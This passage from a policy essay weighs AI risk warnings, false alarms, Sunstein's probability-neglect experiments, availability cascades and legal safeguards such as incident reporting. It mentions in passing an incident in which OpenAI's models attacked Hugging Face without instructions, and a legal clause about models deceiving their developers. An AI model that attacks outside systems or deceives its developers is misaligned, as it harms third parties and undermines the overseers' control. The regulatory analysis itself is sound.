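A company's warning is good evidence of danger only if the company would be much less likely to give it when there was no danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If a chemical company would admit to the danger 20% of the time when it was real and 1% of the time when it wasn't, an admission raises that chance to about 95%. If an AI company would warn 80% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, because warnings also advertise how powerful its models are, a warning raises the chance to only 57%. These figures are invented, but they show why a company that warns often may persuade people less than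 one that hardly ever does.

The risk a company takes by making a statement is therefore a better guide to how reliable it is than the statement's tone. OpenAI's admission that its models had attacked another company was strong evidence because it exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and investigations. A company takes much less risk when it says in general terms that its next model might be dangerous.

### False alarms and dismissed warnings

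False alarms are probably more likely about AI than about chemicals. There are more incidents to start them, and the published counts tend to rise with use and attention. Secrecy leaves room for rumours, as it did with RSA. People may also blame "AI" for the failure of one product, much as shoppers in 1989 avoided unsprayed apples.

But each false alarm should be shorter if someone can test the claim and publish the result. Investigators can use logs and repeat tests to check in a week the kind of claim that took years to check at Love Canal. They can't check a forecast this way, or a discovery that companies and governments keep secret. Even if each scare ends quickly, people may remain uneasy because another incident is already in the news.

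Several of these differences also make a true warning easier to dismiss. A company can reply that it has replaced the faulty model, or that incidents per use are falling, and both statements may be true while the total harm grows. Critics can treat a company's warning as marketing. Slow harms may never produce an event that a database would record. A quick correction can also discredit the next report. The NSA's warning about encryption, for example, came only a day after news reports that the RSA rumour was false.

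## How to tell a hasty rule from an overdue one

A critic who calls a rule hasty may mean that legislators passed it too quickly, that the fear behind it was excessive, or that the rule itself is badly made. Evidence for one of these charges is often poor evidence for the others. For example, Congress passed a sensible drug law in 1938 within a year of a mass poisoning, but took 28 months over Superfund and still chose a liability rule that worked badly for old dumps.

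### What to look for

| Charge | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rule came too fast | Critics had no chance to read the final clauses and object before the vote | A famous incident happened shortly before |
| The fear was excessive | People stay just as worried after learning that the risk is a tenth of what they thought | The feared harm has not happened yet |
| The rule is badly made | It would not have prevented the incident, or it rewards the wrong behaviour | Legislators were frightened when they passed it |
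| The rule was overdue | Officials knew that people were being hurt and had no power to stop it | Campaigners had wanted it for years |

How fast a law seems to have passed depends on when one starts counting, as with California's chatbot law and the Take It Down Act. It also helps to check each clause separately, because a law built mostly from old proposals can include a last-minute change, such as Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on company loans to executives and directors.

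The shark scare of 2001 is a fairly clear case of excessive fear. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe how vivid news coverage that summer led to a public outcry and then to legislation in Florida, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. The precautions taken after the anthrax letters that autumn also look excessive now, but Sunstein and Zeckhauser admit that this could be hindsight, since Americans may have been lucky that nobody was planning a larger attack.

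People can often test a draft rule by asking whether it would have prevented the incident that inspired it. The MONITOR Act's approval rule, for example, would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

A rule can also be both overdue and hasty, for example when legislators ignore a danger for ten years and then write the main clause in a weekend.

### The experiments on probability neglect

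Sunstein argues that strong emotions make people ignore how likely a harm is, which he calls probability neglect. This differs from the availability heuristic, which makes people misjudge the likelihood. Someone who neglects probability may know that flying is very safe and still refuse to fly. Sunstein concedes that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser tested the idea on Harvard law students in 2008. They asked how much each student would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read that the risk was 1 in 100,000 and others that it was 1 in a million. Some also read a vivid description of the cancer eating away at internal organs. The table gives the average amount, with the median in brackets.

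| Cancer risk | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |
| 1 in a million | $59 ($25) | $212 ($200) |

Students offered about four times as much to eliminate the larger risk as the smaller one when the risks were described plainly, but only 18% more when they were described vividly. That 18% difference could easily be due to chance.

Suppose the cancer is always fatal and preventing one death is worth $10 million. Eliminating the larger risk is then worth $100 per person, and eliminating the smaller one is worth $10. The median student who read the plain description offered about the right amount for the larger risk, while the median student who read the vivid description offered 20 times too much for the smaller one. The vivid description left the median for the larger risk at $100, though it should have raised that too if a gruesome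 death is worth paying more to avoid.

The experiment was small, with only 13 to 20 students in each group, and nobody had to pay. Each student also saw only one of the two risks, and "1 in a million" is hard to judge without a comparison. An earlier version with 83 students in Chicago had similar results. A tenfold increase in risk raised the average offer by 173% with the plain description and 81% with the vivid one, but Sunstein reports that the difference between those increases was not statistically significant.

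In the other Harvard experiment, students said how much they would demand to accept a painful but harmless electric shock. The median for a shock that day was $50, whether the chance was 1% or 100%. For a shock a year later, the median was $50 at a 1% chance and $100 at 100%. The averages were about twice as high for a certain shock as for an unlikely one, but a few students had named enormous sums, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With 12 to 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a twofold difference, though probably not a hundredfold one.

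The students did not demand significantly more for a shock a year away, although Sunstein and Zeckhauser had expected the long wait to make them more anxious. The experiment also had no unemotional version for comparison, so it cannot show that emotion caused the neglect. An earlier study by the psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee did include one. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of a shock, the median amounts were $7 and $10.

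Neglecting probability can also make people worry too little. In one study Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying on a single car trip was 1 in 4 million. Many people treat a risk as either zero or serious. An individual may sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 will be harmed. So a chatbot that seems safe to each of its users could still need regulating.

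### Whose judgement should count

In another set of studies, people reacted much more strongly to radiation from nuclear waste than to an equal risk from radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. Their outrage about the waste affected their reactions almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Sunstein sees this as more evidence that emotion makes people neglect probability. But the outrage may be reasonable. Sunstein and Zeckhauser acknowledge in a footnote that people may want compensation for it, and such compensation need not depend on the probability of harm.

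The psychologist Paul Slovic has long defended such reactions. He argues that experts mostly count deaths, while the public also cares whether people chose a risk, whether they can control it and whether it is shared fairly. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), the law professor Dan Kahan calls Sunstein's account the "irrational weigher model" because it treats the public as trying to weigh risks but doing it badly.

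Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argue in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that regulating a risk also means endorsing one contested vision of how people should live, and that cost-benefit analysis conceals this choice. They suggest that the concealment may even be the best defence of Sunstein's programme, since it could spare the law a divisive fight over whose values should win. They think the difficult task is to find procedures that are rational and also respect people with different worldviews, and they don't want governments simply to obey public opinion.

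Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews influence experts as well as the public, so handing a decision to experts does not remove values from it. They think a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing public fears as products of "bounded rationality", the ordinary limits of human reasoning.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replies that cultural differences over risk result largely from those same limits. People pick up beliefs from those around them, so a group can share both a set of values and a mistake about a chemical. He does give values some weight, and accepted in his earlier article that a government should take special care over risks that fall mainly on poor people or cause unusual suffering. But he thinks that when the public and the experts disagree, it is often because the experts know the facts and the public does not.

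Kuran and Sunstein had already rejected both a technocracy in which experts decide everything and a populism in which officials do whatever the majority demands. They say that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power stations, a government could legitimately regulate the power stations first, provided that people prefer this after considering accurate information.

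That division of labour is sensible because engineers are better placed than voters to say how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but have no special authority on whether a fake nude picture is worse than a stolen credit card number. Giving both sides of a dispute the same facts and seeing how much disagreement remains can show whether the dispute is about facts or values. Democrats and Republicans swapped positions on AI within three years, which is very fast for a change in basic values. The swap fits Sunstein's emphasis on social influence better, although AI may also have come to represent different things in that time.

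Sunstein's argument is much weaker for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because nobody can show that the public is neglecting a probability if experts can't agree on what it is. He notes that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case.

### Acting too early and acting too late

Social pressure can hide a danger as well as exaggerate one. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of a campus where people treat women who report rape with contempt. Fewer victims come forward, the campus looks safer than it is, and the next victim is even less likely to report. The same could happen at an AI company where colleagues mock anyone who reports a near miss. Kuran and Sunstein also imagine people who privately believe that global warming is serious but keep quiet because others treat outspoken campaigners as fanatics. They call the resulting mistakes "unavailability errors"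 and warn that these can cause many early deaths.

A legislator has to compare two possible mistakes. Let F be the loss from acting early on a false alarm, L the extra loss from acting late on a true one, and p the probability that the alarm is true. Acting early has the lower expected loss if pL > (1 − p)F, or equivalently if p > F/(F + L).

The table uses invented figures, in billions of dollars. If the alarm is false, a temporary rule costs 1 and a permanent rule costs 20. Delay costs 5 if people can repair most of the harm and 50 if they can't.

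| Rule | Harm | Act early if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Irreversible | 2% |
| Permanent | Irreversible | 29% |
| Temporary | Mostly repairable | 17% |
| Permanent | Mostly repairable | 80% |

Suppose one adviser thinks there is a 3% chance that an AI system will do irreversible harm, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. Both should support the temporary rule and oppose the permanent one, so they don't have to agree on the probability, which nobody can measure well.

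The comparison assumes that the temporary rule and its effects are temporary. But legislators may extend the rule, and a company that closes a product because of a short ban may never bring it back. A ban on a useful medical AI could also cause deaths, which repeal can't undo. The comparison also assumes that the rule would prevent all of the irreversible harm. If it would prevent only half, the threshold for the temporary rule rises from 2% to about 4%.

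Waiting is more reasonable when an answer will come soon. Five days was enough to learn that Anthropic's papers were not about RSA. But waiting for proof makes little sense when the proof would be the disaster the rule is meant to prevent.

The calculation stops being useful when the possible loss is enormous. If L is a million billion dollars, even the permanent rule is worthwhile at any probability above 0.002%, and nobody can tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above or below that. Almost any precaution would pass. A strict rule could also increase some other extreme risk, for example by leaving the most powerful systems to a less careful developer. With extreme risks on both sides, the calculation can't show whether the rule is worthwhile.

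### How people use the word "cascade" to dismiss warnings

Kuran and Sunstein's theory is popular with people who distrust public alarm. In *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen calls it the most important idea he has come across in 20 years. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that helped fund a campaign against strict state AI laws. His essay never mentions AI, but its argument could be used against almost any warning. He writes that the purpose of the news media, politicians, activists, experts, professors and startup founders is to start and spread cascades, and he admits that he is trying to start one about the theory itself.

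Andreessen also says that the presence, size or absence of a cascade is no evidence of whether its topic is important. That is roughly right, so calling a fear a cascade does not refute it. He says democracy and individualism also spread through cascades.

His version leaves out much of what made the original useful. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledged that cascades can do good, and they described forces that can keep beliefs in line with the facts. If every expert's purpose is to spread alarm, nobody is left to check whether a particular alarm is true.

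The label can produce the silence that Kuran and Sunstein warned about. An engineer who expects to be called hysterical has a good reason to keep a safety problem to herself. Anyone who dismisses a warning as a cascade should therefore be able to cite evidence that people are copying one another and explain why the warning is wrong. But Andreessen's financial interest in light regulation doesn't make him wrong.

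### Testing the safeguards on AI

Kuran and Sunstein proposed peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public website about risks. Other safeguards come from transport safety and the drafting of laws. The table shows the status of each safeguard in December 2026.

| Safeguard | Does it exist in law? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | US agencies must use it for influential science, but AI companies have no general duty to | Delay |
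| Cost-benefit analysis | US agencies must do it for major rules, but Congress need not | Undercounts harms that are hard to measure |
| Public risk information | No official site compares AI risks with others | Cheap, but may spread alarm |
| Incident reporting | Yes, for some AI systems in the EU and California | Staff time, and a reason to conceal incidents |
| Independent investigation | For transport accidents, including those with self-driving cars | A permanent staff; the NTSB costs about $140 million a year |
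| Rules with defined triggers | Partly, in the EU | Triggers go out of date |
| Expiry and review clauses | Review clauses are common, expiry clauses rare | Uncertainty and repeated lobbying |

Peer review worked well for Anthropic's lattice paper, because outside cryptographers could check the mathematics and say that nobody needed to panic. It would work much less well for a forecast such as Jacob Coxon's. Kuran and Sunstein note that where events are hard to predict, experts with scientific models tend to be more overconfident than people who realise how little they know. They also suggest keeping reviewers' names secret, because reviewers may be afraid to question a popular alarm. Secrecy might protect honest sceptics, but it would make it harder to spot a reviewer who works for a rival company.

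Cost-benefit analysis can stop a rule that sounds obviously right. When American regulators considered requiring small children to use their own safety seats on planes, the analysis showed that the extra expense would lead more families to drive and that more people would die overall. Cost-benefit analysis can also support action. Kuran and Sunstein say it amply justified phasing out lead, and they cite an estimate that better priorities could save 60,000 more American lives a year at no extra cost.

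Italy's order against ChatGPT is a harder case, because economists measured the lost work but not the gain in privacy. Leaving the privacy gain out of an analysis would have made the order look unjustified, and guessing its size could have produced any answer. Listing the effects would still have been useful, because officials might have noticed that they could demand most of the same changes without an immediate halt.

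Sunstein's own later work exposes a problem with the public website. Kuran and Sunstein wanted it to set out both sides of a scientific dispute in language a high-school student could follow. But Sunstein describes an experiment in which people received a high and a low estimate of a risk, one from industry and one from government, and gave more weight to the high estimate whichever source it came from. During the RSA rumour, a trusted page saying that no public evidence supported the claim might have calmed people who looked for the facts, but one that gave the rumour equal space could have made things worse.

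The law has taken incident reporting further than any other safeguard. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems 15 days to report a serious incident after they establish that the system probably caused it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil the evidence. But the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, so Article 73 may have little effect before then. A separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

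California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. This duty is too narrow, because it may well not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, the year's most important AI incident. The law covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, although a clause about models that deceive their developers might have applied to the attack.

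Widening the duty would produce many more reports, most of them trivial, and companies would worry that each report could be used against them in court. Aviation offers a partial answer, since American pilots can usually avoid a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. Similar protection would encourage AI companies to report near misses, but it should not exempt them from compensating victims, because a company could then avoid paying for damage by reporting it.

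The NTSB's investigation of the 2018 Uber crash shows how an independent body can help legislators. The NTSB published preliminary facts after about two months and its conclusions after 20 months. It blamed both the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and Uber's poor safety culture. It also found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A legislator who had heard only about the distracted driver would have missed this design fault. Twenty months is too long to wait with most AI models, so the preliminary report would matter most in an AI investigation. By contrast, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI chose its own outside reviewers.

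Legislators can also write a rule in advance and specify what will trigger it. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. The threshold is easy to check, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A trigger based on behaviour would have fitted the July attack better. For example, if a model attacked an outside computer without instructions, a law could require its developer to stop testing it until independent engineers had checked the containment. Opponents could debate that rule in a quiet year, and it would apply regardless of how much press coverage an attack received. The developer would still have a reason to argue that the attack didn't trigger the rule.

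A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule, while an expiry clause ends the rule unless legislators renew it. The European Commission must review the AI Act's list of high-risk uses every year, and from 2027 a California agency must recommend annual updates to the definitions in the state's frontier AI law. The Take It Down Act would benefit from a review that required platforms to publish how many lawful pictures they had removed by mistake. Automatic expiry would be riskier, because victims could lose their protection if Congress deadlocked. Expiry makes more sense for an emergency ban on a type of AI testing, because the government imposes the ban before it knows much and should have to justify keeping it once it knows more.
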